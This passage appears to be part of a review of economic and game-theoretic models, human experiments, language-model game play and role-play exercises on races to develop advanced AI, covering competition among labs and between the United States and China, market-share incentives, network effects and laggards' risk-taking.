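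Polborn's result offers little comfort, for two reasons. First, it assumes that all developers face the same unknown limit, so at a given level of restriction either everyone is safe or nobody is. If their failures were less correlated, the extra chances of disaster could outweigh the developers' greater caution. Second, everyone being as reckless as possible is always an equilibrium, because restraint by one developer is pointless when the others show none. The formula applies only if the developers settle on the best outcome available to them.

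### How much faster a race might go

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect of rivalry. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. It devotes a fixed 5 per cent to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Greater capability and sudden jumps in it both increase the danger. The danger falls as safety researchers learn more, and slower development gives them more time to do so.

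Suppose three labs are racing, and one considers finishing a month later. By Gan's formula, the delay would cost that lab 2.75 per cent of its expected earnings. Only 0.25 percentage points of this come from waiting longer for profits, and the other 2.5 come from its lower chance of winning the commercial prize.

The lab's system carries only a third of the total danger, so its delay removes only a third of the danger that a delay by all three labs would remove. It will therefore accept the month's delay only if a delay by all three would cut the total danger by three times 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent a month. (Gan measures danger as a hazard that adds up over time. In the basic case, a cut of this size would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent.) Under a common rule that set the same pace for all three labs, a cut of just 0.25 per cent would justify the delay,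 because no lab would lose ground to another.

| | Cut in danger needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

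The table's row for three racing labs is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that labs would spend half of their computing power on capability. Gan then chose the strength of the contest that would make three labs behave this way. The other rows show what the model implies if these figures and assumptions are right.

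The gap depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, an improvement of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Three racing labs would then accept a month's delay for a cut in danger of only 1.7 per cent. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, competition for the prize cannot explain the assumed speed, because labs would race at least that hard just to get their profits sooner. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent, although the researchers were not asked specifically about development at full speed.

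The model's result also depends on time making AI safer. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The model does not count customers' payments, which helps explain why the common rule nearly stops capability research. A real industry that agreed on a pace would still have paying customers asking for better products.

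The effect of adding labs also depends on how danger is divided among them. In the table, each of four labs carries a quarter of the total danger, so adding a fourth lab makes the other three less dangerous. Gan also tries giving every lab a fixed amount of danger. The cut needed for a lab to accept a month's delay is then 7.5 per cent with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. As in Polborn's model, additional rivals eventually stop making each lab less careful. But total danger still rises with each lab added in Gan's calculations, which run from one lab to five, because there are more labs to go wrong.

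Gan finds that open source could remove the race. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed everyone up and endanger everyone equally. The labs would then choose the same slow pace as they would under a common rule.

Real publication is slower and less complete than this. A lab that releases its findings after six months has had a six-month head start, and private research gives developers a reason to race again. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings without sharing any of their own. The model covers only catastrophic failure and loss of control, not the misuse that becomes possible when a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, which differs from publishing research.

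### Whether there is a race

All these models assume that arriving first brings a large prize. The law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt this. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but they see no such moment in AI, where other countries will catch up with any country that gets ahead. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The release still showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Companies can also copy each other more directly. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for use in training. Arbel and Tokson add that customers switch easily between AI products, so the first company to arrive has little hold on the market.

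If they are right and developers know it, developers should have less reason to cut corners. When Gan makes the prize depend half as much on arriving early, the chance of catastrophe with three labs falls from 75 to 49 per cent. When arriving early brings no advantage, the chance falls to 12 per cent. That is still twice the figure under a common rule, because each lab still ignores the danger it creates for the others.

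Leaks make winning less valuable, because rivals can copy the winner, but they also keep developers close together. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can be careful and still win only if it is well ahead, so leaks remove the lead that would let a developer slow down.

Even if there is no decisive prize now, there may be one later, because an AI system that could improve itself might turn a small lead into a very large one. Arbel and Tokson expect the gains from self-improvement to diminish, with chips, factories and electricity as the main limits. They could be wrong, and a developer might race for the prize without being sure it exists. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the industry's behaviour makes sense only if its leaders believe that the winner will decide the fate of humanity. Governments can hold similar beliefs. Arbel and Tokson quote the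 American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They worry most that thinking of AI as a race makes it less safe, whether or not there is anything to win.

Another objection is that customers punish carelessness. A company whose assistant deletes files or invents legal cases will lose business to one whose assistant doesn't, so competition could make products safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* agrees that fierce competition should lead companies to invest a good deal in preventing many kinds of accident. For such accidents, safety is part of quality, and models that leave out customers probably overestimate the harm from rivalry.

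Customers are a much weaker safeguard against catastrophe. They cannot easily tell whether a model would help a stranger make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control, and they could not switch suppliers after a disaster that ended the market. The paper cites a growing number of reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous abilities as evidence that companies neglect these dangers. So a developer could become less careful about the most serious faults even while it takes more care over the ones its customers notice.

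China may not be racing to build AGI. *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, a commentator's blog post, argues that American companies are chasing AGI while China tries to spread AI through its economy, with targets of 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Rendall and colleagues also saw little sign that China was rushing to build superintelligence. But a national adoption target is weak evidence of what individual Chinese developers want, and a government can pursue both adoption and AGI. Even if China is not racing, American companies still compete with one another.

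The research organisation RAND has modelled nations' choice between speeding up AGI development and holding back, and suggests that incentives will continue to favour speed. The model is based on the benefits a government expects from being first, so its conclusion would not apply to Chinese leaders if they saw little benefit in that.

A country can also race against a rival that is barely competing. During the Second World War, scientists in both the United States and Germany worried that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Polborn recounts a claim by Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, that this worry contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb. The Americans did not know how far Germany had got. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of their project, first said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, but he later agreed to continue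 if the chance was below about three in a million. The project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, according to a source that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite.

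## Does it help or harm that the rivals differ from one another?

Most race models assume that the rivals are identical or differ only in capability. Real projects differ in several ways at once, and each study of diversity defines it differently. Two developers may build different kinds of system, have unequal influence over their industry, or be at different distances from the goal. None of the studies models nationality itself, so anyone who applies them to countries must first judge which of these differences exist between projects in different countries.

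### Different technology

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, ask when two firms will release AI systems before they know whether the systems are safe. Their model has two periods. A firm that deploys its system in the first period learns by the end of that period whether the system is safe, and withdraws it if it isn't. A firm that waits can spend the first period testing. The tests never flag a safe system as unsafe, but they may miss an unsafe one.

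Both systems have the same chance of being unsafe, and the two risks may be correlated, since developers build many AI products on a few underlying models. A firm that deploys first keeps more than half of the market when the other arrives, provided its system proves safe. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this, such as the data a firm collects from its users and the trouble customers have in switching.

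An example with invented numbers shows how similar technology can make firms hurry. Suppose a firm with the whole market earns 100 in a period if its system is safe and loses 100 if it is unsafe. If the chance that the system is unsafe is 56 per cent, deploying it untested loses 12 on average. Suppose also that tests are perfect and that a firm which deploys first keeps 80 per cent of the market instead of 50.

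That extra 30 per cent matters only if both systems are safe. If the rival's system is unsafe, the tests will keep it off the market, and the firm will have all the customers whether it hurried or not. The expected gain from a head start is therefore that 30 per cent multiplied by the chance that both systems are safe. Correlation between the systems raises this chance, even though it makes neither system safer on its own.

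| Correlation between the two risks | Chance that both systems are safe | Value of a head start | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 5.8 | Both wait |
| Half | 32% | 9.5 | Both wait, or both deploy early |
| Complete | 44% | 13.2 | Both deploy early |

In the bottom row, a head start is worth more than the 12 a firm expects to lose by deploying an untested system, so each firm deploys early whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. In the top row, a head start is worth less than half of that loss, so both firms wait.

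The middle row shows what Choi and colleagues mean by "fear of missing out", which comes from incentives rather than panic. No firm would go first, because 9.5 is less than 12. But if a firm expects its rival to deploy early, deploying too becomes worthwhile, because the two would share the market and the expected loss, which falls to 6 each. So both firms may rush only because each expects the other to, leaving each 6 worse off than if both had waited.

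Imperfect tests make the model more complicated, but closer correlation still makes this kind of race more likely wherever it can occur. In this model, different designs therefore make such a race less likely.

How much differences in design calm the race depends on how dangerous the systems are. At a 56 per cent risk, going from no correlation to complete correlation more than doubles the value of a head start. At a 5 per cent risk, the same change raises that value by only about 5 per cent, because the rival's system would almost certainly be safe anyway. Differences in design therefore do little to restrain firms that think their systems are probably safe.

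Making the rivals' designs somewhat different helps only if it leads the firms to wait, and it can do harm if they rush anyway. Less correlated failures make it more likely that at least one system is unsafe. In the example, that chance is 56 per cent for two hastily deployed systems whose failures are completely correlated, and 68 per cent if the correlation is one half.

### Learning from a rival's mistakes

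But similarity can also make firms hold back. If two systems are so alike that they are either both safe or both unsafe, a firm can wait for its rival to deploy and learn whether its own system is safe without risking its own money.

Suppose the risks are completely correlated, each system has a 63 per cent chance of being unsafe, and tests catch only three-quarters of unsafe systems. The other numbers stay the same. If both firms deploy early, each expects to earn 5.5. If neither does, each expects 4.7. If only one does, it expects 3.6, while the firm that waits expects 7.4. Each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so neither deploys early, although both would earn more if both did.

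In Choi and colleagues' model, as the chance of an unsafe system rises, the main problem changes from rushed entry to too little entry, which they call insufficient entry. At very high risk, neither firm deploys early even if the two cooperate. Too little entry can also occur when the firms' designs are unrelated, because a firm may wait if its rival will probably fail and leave it the whole market.

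"Too little" here is judged by the firms' combined profits. Choi and colleagues find that if the harm to society is large enough, and the two periods matter about equally, the public is best off when neither firm deploys early. Free riding would then help the public by keeping untested systems off the market.

The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further damage. This may be realistic for a faulty product on a company's own servers, but not for published weights or a system that has escaped control. The model covers when firms release their systems, but does not let them spend more on making those systems safe, which Choi and colleagues name as a gap for later work.

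Choi and colleagues suggest supporting open-weight models, because cheap alternatives would reduce the advantage of going first. But if many developers then built on the same open-weight model, their risks would become more correlated, which encourages a race in the paper's theoretical model. Choi and colleagues also recommend giving academic researchers more computing power and data, which would be more likely to produce new designs.

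### Near and distant prizes

Developers can also differ in how many others they compete with and influence. The main study of this difference builds on a simpler game in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In the basic version, two teams race through rounds of development to win a large prize. In each round, a team plays either SAFE or UNSAFE. A SAFE team pays for precautions, while an UNSAFE team avoids that cost and moves faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. Each team also earns a little from its products in each round, though an UNSAFE team may earn nothing in a round if it is caught.

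Han and colleagues use a prize of 10,000. When the race takes a careful team 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, far more than the 4 that the product market is worth. Suppose a careless team is one and a half times as fast and has a 60 per cent chance of a setback. Leaving out the small product earnings, a team's average winnings per round are:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
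|---|---|---|
| Team plays SAFE | 50 | 0 |
| Team plays UNSAFE | 60 | 30 |

Each team does better by being careless, whatever its rival does, but two careless teams win 30 each when they could have won 50. The zero in the table harshly assumes that a careful team never wins the prize from a careless rival, even if the rival has a setback. That would make sense if the setback were a disaster that ended the race for everyone. If it harmed only the careless team, the careful one could still win, and the game would probably exaggerate the temptation to cut corners.

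The teams in this game don't calculate their best choice. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 teams that meet in pairs and tend to copy others that have earned more. With a near prize, the outcome depends on the chance of a setback:

- Below 33 per cent, carelessness spreads, and the teams earn more on average than they would by being careful.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, carelessness still spreads, but the teams would earn more if they were all careful.
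- Above 78 per cent, carefulness spreads without any help from a regulator.

The upper limit is the point at which careful and careless teams earn the same against an even mix of rivals. A careful team averages 25 a round and a careless one 112.5 before setbacks, so the careless team earns less once setbacks destroy more than about 78 per cent of its winnings. Adding teams widens the middle range, because a larger group is more likely to contain a careless team that wins the race. Some teams copy their rival's last move, but this does not change the overall result when the prize is near.

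When the prize is distant, the problem can reverse. If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, and product earnings matter much more. Suppose a careless team has a 50 per cent chance of being found out in each round. Two careful teams then earn 1 each, and two careless teams earn 1.5 each before setbacks. But when a careful team meets a careless one, the careful team earns 1.8 and the careless team at most 1.2, so carefulness spreads. If setbacks are rare, the teams end up more careful than is good for their own earnings.

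Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should sometimes encourage risk-taking when the prize is distant. This follows only if the teams' earnings are a good measure of the benefit to society, which they would not be if a setback could kill people outside the race. The distinction between near and distant prizes is still useful, because developers may differ in how near they believe the prize is. A company that expects AGI in two years has more reason to cut corners than one that expects to sell ordinary software for decades, even if they are equally able and have the same rivals.

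### Unequal influence

In the game's basic form, every team is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) puts the teams on networks instead. Each team races against its neighbours and adds up its winnings, and teams tend to copy neighbours that have earned more.

In one kind of network, 1,024 teams are arranged in a grid and each has four neighbours. In the others, 1,000 teams have about four neighbours on average, but a few hubs have very many and most teams have only a few. Cimpeanu and colleagues used two versions of these unequal networks, and in one of them a team's neighbours are often neighbours of each other.

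On the grid, teams were about as careless as when everyone could meet everyone. When the prize was near, carelessness was less common on the unequal networks for almost every combination of speed and risk. It fell most where neighbours were often linked to each other. The range in which teams were too careless shrank but did not disappear, and inequality helped least at the lower end of that range.

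A likely reason is that neighbours copy a hub, so it ends up racing against teams that behave as it does. In the earlier example, a careless hub then wins only 30 a round from each neighbour, while a careful hub wins 50. Over many rounds of copying, careful hubs therefore become richer, and more teams imitate them.

This explanation fits another result from Cimpeanu and colleagues. When they divided each team's winnings by its number of neighbours, so that hubs no longer gained an advantage just from having many contests, the benefit almost vanished and the teams behaved much as they did on the grid.

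When the prize was distant, inequality encouraged teams to take risks where that raised their earnings, but sometimes also where caution would have been better.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some teams permanently careful, starting with the best-connected. When the prize was near, converting these hubs sharply reduced carelessness among the other teams. When the prize was distant, converting only the largest hub, one team in a thousand, was usually enough to make the whole population careful. But when every team could meet every other team, making a tenth of them permanently careful had little effect on the rest.

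This suggests that regulators should concentrate on a few influential developers instead of treating all developers alike. Cimpeanu and colleagues also advise studying how developers are connected before writing rules, because regulators who assume that all developers are equally connected may intervene unnecessarily.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would work for frontier AI. About fifteen developers are at or near the frontier, and many of them compete directly, so they look more like a group where everyone meets everyone than a network of 1,000 teams with a few hubs. The benefit also takes thousands of rounds of imitation to build up. Developers could plausibly copy one another's testing practices over several generations of models, but there may be no second round after the first uncontrollable AGI.

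Cimpeanu and colleagues report the share of teams that are careless, but a low share may not prevent a disaster where safety depends on the weakest project. If a policy cut the share from a half to a tenth, one or two of fifteen developers would still be careless, and that might be enough for a disaster.

Above all, the study's teams differ only in their connections. They all have the same technology, speed and risk of a setback, and none belongs to a country. The study is therefore evidence about large and small players, but it provides little evidence about whether it is safer to have both American and Chinese ones.

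### Leaders and laggards

At any given moment, countries are more likely to differ in capability than in anything else. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a large and visible gap is good for safety, because the leader can be careful and still win, and the weaker teams never finish. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind can deploy its technology anyway, so a gap can be more dangerous than a tie.

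In their model, two states compete for a technology that would give one of them a decisive military or political advantage. Each state's knowledge grows at random through three levels, and at the top level the technology is safe and reliable. Before then, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. In one of their examples, the most powerful version a state can build has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time the state tries it, compared with 1 per cent for a version one step below.

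A disaster harms both states and is worse for each than losing. How much a state minds losing depends on its enmity, which runs from 0 to 1, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

In a simplified case, a laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 39 per cent chance of winning and an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster, so deploying is worthwhile if its enmity is above 0.22. If its chance of winning is 9 per cent and the risk of disaster is unchanged, its enmity must be above 0.55, and if its chance is 1 per cent, above about 0.92. The most dangerous laggard is therefore one that would hate to lose and is close enough to have a real chance of winning.

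If such a laggard catches up, it may become more careful, because it can then deploy an equally powerful system with a 1 per cent risk instead of 11. In that case, the total danger falls as the gap closes. But if enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, it deploys nothing until it has caught up, so closing the gap adds danger. If enmity is low enough, both states wait until the technology is safe.

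A reckless laggard can also make the leader less careful, because the leader may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues find that in a race among three states, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than a three-way tie or a single leader, if enmity and the laggards' abilities are both moderate.

An experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), also links being behind to unsafe choices. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a related model of sharing technical knowledge. They find that when the rewards of leading are high, the size of the gap between rivals determines whether they can avoid a race.

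*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a more hopeful view of a gap between rivals. In this model, safety research advances at a steady pace, and the danger depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of it. A leader that sees too much danger can pause until safety research or its rival catches up. Meanwhile, the follower can race without adding danger, because its system is not yet the most capable one. This pacing is an equilibrium, and a flat-out race is not, if the danger is high enough, but the firms race if the danger is low.

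The two models give different results for laggards because their assumptions about safety knowledge differ. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms benefit from the same safety research, so a follower uses capabilities that the world has had more time to make safe. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, each state has to learn safety methods for itself, so a laggard can cause a disaster with a technology that its rival already knows how to handle. Which model fits better depends largely on whether safety methods spread between countries.

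### What a border changes

Enmity is the quantity that most clearly depends on which countries are competing. Stafford and colleagues, for example, think Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with an American weapon, whereas Russia might. The same reasoning suggests that the United States would worry less about a French or Canadian competitor behind it than about a Chinese one. But enmity, meaning how bad it would be to lose, is different from doubt about what the other side will do, so a government could trust everything its rival said and still be desperate to beat it.

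The gap between the United States and China may be in the dangerous range. Some Chinese models are less than a year behind, so their developers are capable, and American limits on chip sales are meant to keep them behind. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, holding back a hostile rival without putting it out of the race could be the worst policy. They suggest that if the two countries grew more hostile, the world might be safer if others helped the laggard catch up or helped the leader pull further ahead. But they warn against applying this too generally and think reducing the enmity may be better. Nobody knows how much either government would risk to avoid losing, or what a Chinese developer could gain by gambling, so applying the model's dangerous case to the present is a guess.

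Borders can also make it harder to know how strong a rival is. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), a later version of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, cites earlier work in which a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, while one that learns it is far behind may give up. But a foreign rival isn't always harder to judge than a domestic one. Anyone can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, whereas an American company cannot inspect another American company's unreleased systems.

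It is less clear that separate supply chains make AI systems fail differently. A Chinese developer may use different chips because it cannot buy the best American ones, but the same training method can produce the same flaw on either kind of chip. Developers in both countries also use much of the same research and training text. If that makes their risks highly correlated, having developers in different countries will do little to calm the kind of race Choi and colleagues describe.

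Separate markets could do more to calm the race. In the market-share model, firms hurry because they want to take customers from each other. If American and Chinese companies mostly sell to different customers, a company that gets ahead in one country takes few customers from companies in the other. Governments might still race for military advantage, but the model can't measure how strongly.

Separate research communities might produce more varied designs, which would make shared failures less likely. But they would also slow the spread of safety methods, and a careful company that others imitate at home might have no influence abroad. In the networks studied by Cimpeanu and colleagues, that loss of influence would be like cutting the links between a hub and half of its neighbours, a case they did not test.

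Sharing safety methods across borders may not always help either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes how making a technology safer can tempt states to use it sooner. In an example with fairly low enmity, neither state deploys its most powerful version when each attempt has more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster, but both deploy theirs at every stage when the chance is below about 17 per cent. A modest improvement in safety can therefore increase the total danger. When enmity is high, states are more likely to be deploying their most powerful versions already, so making those versions safer is more likely to help. If this is right, the case for sharing safety methods is stronger between bitter rivals than between friendly ones, although bitter rivals are presumably less willing to share.

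A difference in safety can become a reason to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* mostly assumes two identical players, but it also describes a "Saviour's Trap" that can arise when they differ in their beliefs about the danger or their spending on safety research. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's would have a 40 per cent chance. It can then reason that winning would make a catastrophe less likely, even if hurrying raises its own risk to 30 per cent. Its rival may believe the reverse. National differences could make this worse, because each side could easily believe that the other's rules were weaker and would struggle to check.

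## Do people in experiments behave as the race models predict?

The race models predict how players respond to danger, to rivals and to their own position, but few researchers have tested these predictions on people. The closest test is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the two-team race that Han and colleagues had simulated into an online game for paid volunteers.

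### A race for two pounds

Each player acted as a company racing against one other. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid better in the round itself. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, while an Unsafe player facing a Safe one earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

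The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

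The table shows the average number of units a player would earn if neither player ever changed their choice. The figures are calculated from the rules and the expected length of nine rounds.

| Player's choice, rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe, Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe, Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

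At the two higher risks, a pair does much better if both players are careful. But care is hard to sustain, because a player can win without choosing Unsafe every round. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, doing so raises the player's average earnings from 59 units to about 99.

### How people responded to danger

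The theory predicts that people will respond sharply to risk. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the experiment's accompanying model, in which players copy strategies that earn more. In its main version, players choose Unsafe 99 per cent of the time when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 98 per cent of the time when it is 60 per cent, and 2 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent. From the second round on, real players chose Unsafe 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time at those risk levels. They were more careful than the theory predicts when the risk was low or moderate, and far less careful when it was high.

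Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and expected a player's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither. They added the 10 per cent group after seeing that people were not behaving as the original model predicted. That group chose Unsafe about eight percentage points more often than the others, a difference that is only just statistically significant. It also contained a much larger share of South Africans, and the difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for the players' nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

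A version of the model does roughly match the results, but only with a lot of noise in how players switch strategies. In the main version, a player who compares its strategy with one that earns 50 units more almost always switches, but in the best-fitting version it switches only 62 per cent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han chose that version to fit the data, so the match is not a successful prediction.

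The mismatch may arise partly because the model describes a population in which successful strategies have had time to spread, whereas each volunteer played a single race. Developers racing to build AGI may also get only one race, and if so, the experiment could be more realistic than the model.

### Rivals' choices and falling behind

After finding no support for their main predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to follow their rivals. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. The riders in the example of the two pizza shops behave the same way. People whose first choice was Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

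The size of the link between rivals' behaviour depends on the method. In a regression that gives each pair of players its own general level of carelessness, the estimate shrinks by more than half and narrowly misses significance. This adjustment may be too strict, since two players who keep provoking each other raise their pair's general level, and adjusting for that level removes some of the effect being measured. Still, the link is less certain than it appears from the first figure.

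The evidence that falling behind makes people careless is weaker than the paper's title implies. In the fullest regressions, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe only if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. That result is significant when the regression includes each player's first choice (p = 0.048), but not without it (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. Choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead, so the leaders probably included many people who had favoured it from the start. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading their estimates as cause and effect.

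In several older contest experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han cite, people took greater risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took more of the prize. These results make it more plausible that a laggard would gamble, as in the model of Stafford and colleagues, but the AI race experiment itself adds little evidence for this.

The experiment also can't show that rivalry made anyone less careful, because every participant had a rival. Unsafe development earned more in each round, and participants might have chosen it just as often without one. Testing this would require a group with no rival.

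### Nationality and the number of rivals

Nationality, included as a control in the regressions, did not predict Unsafe choices. This is weak evidence about countries. South Africans made up 44 per cent of the participants and Poles 11 per cent, and everyone else, from more than 40 countries, was grouped together. Even for South Africans, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. If other players had an even chance of choosing Unsafe, the South Africans' chance could plausibly have been from 47 to 59 per cent. For Poles, the range is about 40 to 56 per cent.

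More importantly, players were anonymous and didn't know where their rivals came from. The regression therefore tests whether South Africans play differently from other people, but the argument about many countries depends on whether people play differently against a foreigner, especially one from a hostile country. A difference between volunteers on a survey website also wouldn't reveal much about their governments.

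No published experiment appears to have varied the number of people in an AI race or paired players by country. Race models make different predictions about whether a third or tenth rival makes the others more reckless, and these predictions therefore seem to be untested. Experiments on ordinary contests don't settle the question either, because how much risk people take in them also depends on the rules, their gender and whether they have won or lost before.

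### Language models as players

Language models, which cost little to run and don't drop out, can replace people when a fifteen-player race would be too expensive. Pham, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same race against copies of themselves. Some of the races had three to five players.

Pham and colleagues first checked whether a model could follow the game, since a model that loses track of the score cannot be responding to falling behind. They put 685 test questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and never misread the earnings for a single round. But it could work out the current state of the race from earlier moves only 37 per cent of the time, update it after a new move 22 per cent of the time, and calculate expected earnings 17 per cent of the time. In another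 test, they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and presented the same rules with different stories. The story affected the model's choices only when P stood for Safe.

These checks covered only Qwen2.5-7B, which is not one of the seven models in the main comparison. Those seven are mostly newer and may follow the game much better, but nobody has shown that they do. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices for five of them, alongside the human figures.

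| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the danger rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly reacted to it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply. It chose Unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and in almost none when it was 90 per cent. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33 per cent implies that it nearly always chose Safe at 60 per cent too. At each level of risk, it therefore mostly followed whichever of the two steady courses in the earlier table earns more for a pair of identical players. A player that can count on its rival to think as it does need not fear being overtaken,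 but people and competing laboratories cannot count on this.

GPT-5.4 nano seems to choose its moves differently from people, although its average behaviour looks similar. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move. The rival's last choice carried 48 per cent of the weight in predictions for people, but only 7 per cent in predictions for GPT-5.4 nano.

People also varied much more than copies of any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns of play. All eleven appeared among the human players, whereas 95 per cent of GPT-5 nano's games fell into three. The lack of variety among copies is a serious drawback for studying a danger that may come from the least careful actor, because a group of copies is unlikely to include the occasional reckless player that a group of people would.

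In the larger races, which used only the two OpenAI models, extra competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, while GPT-5.4 nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. GPT-5.4 nano chose Unsafe only about 55 per cent of the time in two-player races, but Pham and colleagues ran those races under different conditions, so the rise can't be attributed to the third player alone. The number of players also changes the earnings. Three careful players each gain a third of a unit per round, while five careful players each lose a fifth of a unit. An experiment on the number of rivals would need to keep the earnings and other conditions constant.

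The description of the company's chief executive in the prompt affected the language models' choices far more than an extra rival did. In the runs where Pham and colleagues included this description, changing it from the most cautious version to the most daring raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured taste for risk had almost no relation to how they played. The results of using language models to simulate American and Chinese laboratories will therefore probably depend heavily on how the prompt describes each side.

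### Simulation games

Experts and officials have also played out AI races in person, in games that are much more detailed than the £2 race and much harder to interpret. The best known is Intelligence Rising. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it typically has four teams, representing governments such as those of China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and takes four to five hours.

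Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) describe an early form of the game in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, written after more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants each. They designed it partly to train AI developers and policy professionals, though players' knowledge of AI and geopolitics varied widely. In one version, eight people played the American and Chinese presidents, their defence chiefs, the heads of Alphabet and Tencent, and the heads of those companies' AI laboratories. Each turn, they negotiated, assigned their limited AI talent to research or products, openly or secretly, and then rolled dice to determine what succeeded.

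In almost every game, players put all the resources they could into more advanced AI, even when they didn't know what it would be worth and earlier advances had proved dangerous. This fits the race models. But players also made agreements on safety, which were often necessary for everyone to reach a good outcome. Agreements came more easily when cooperation began early or when players recognised a common threat, such as an unsafe technology close to completion or a major accident. Sometimes such a threat led players to forgive earlier spying and sabotage. The simplest race models exclude such agreements because their players cannot talk to one another.

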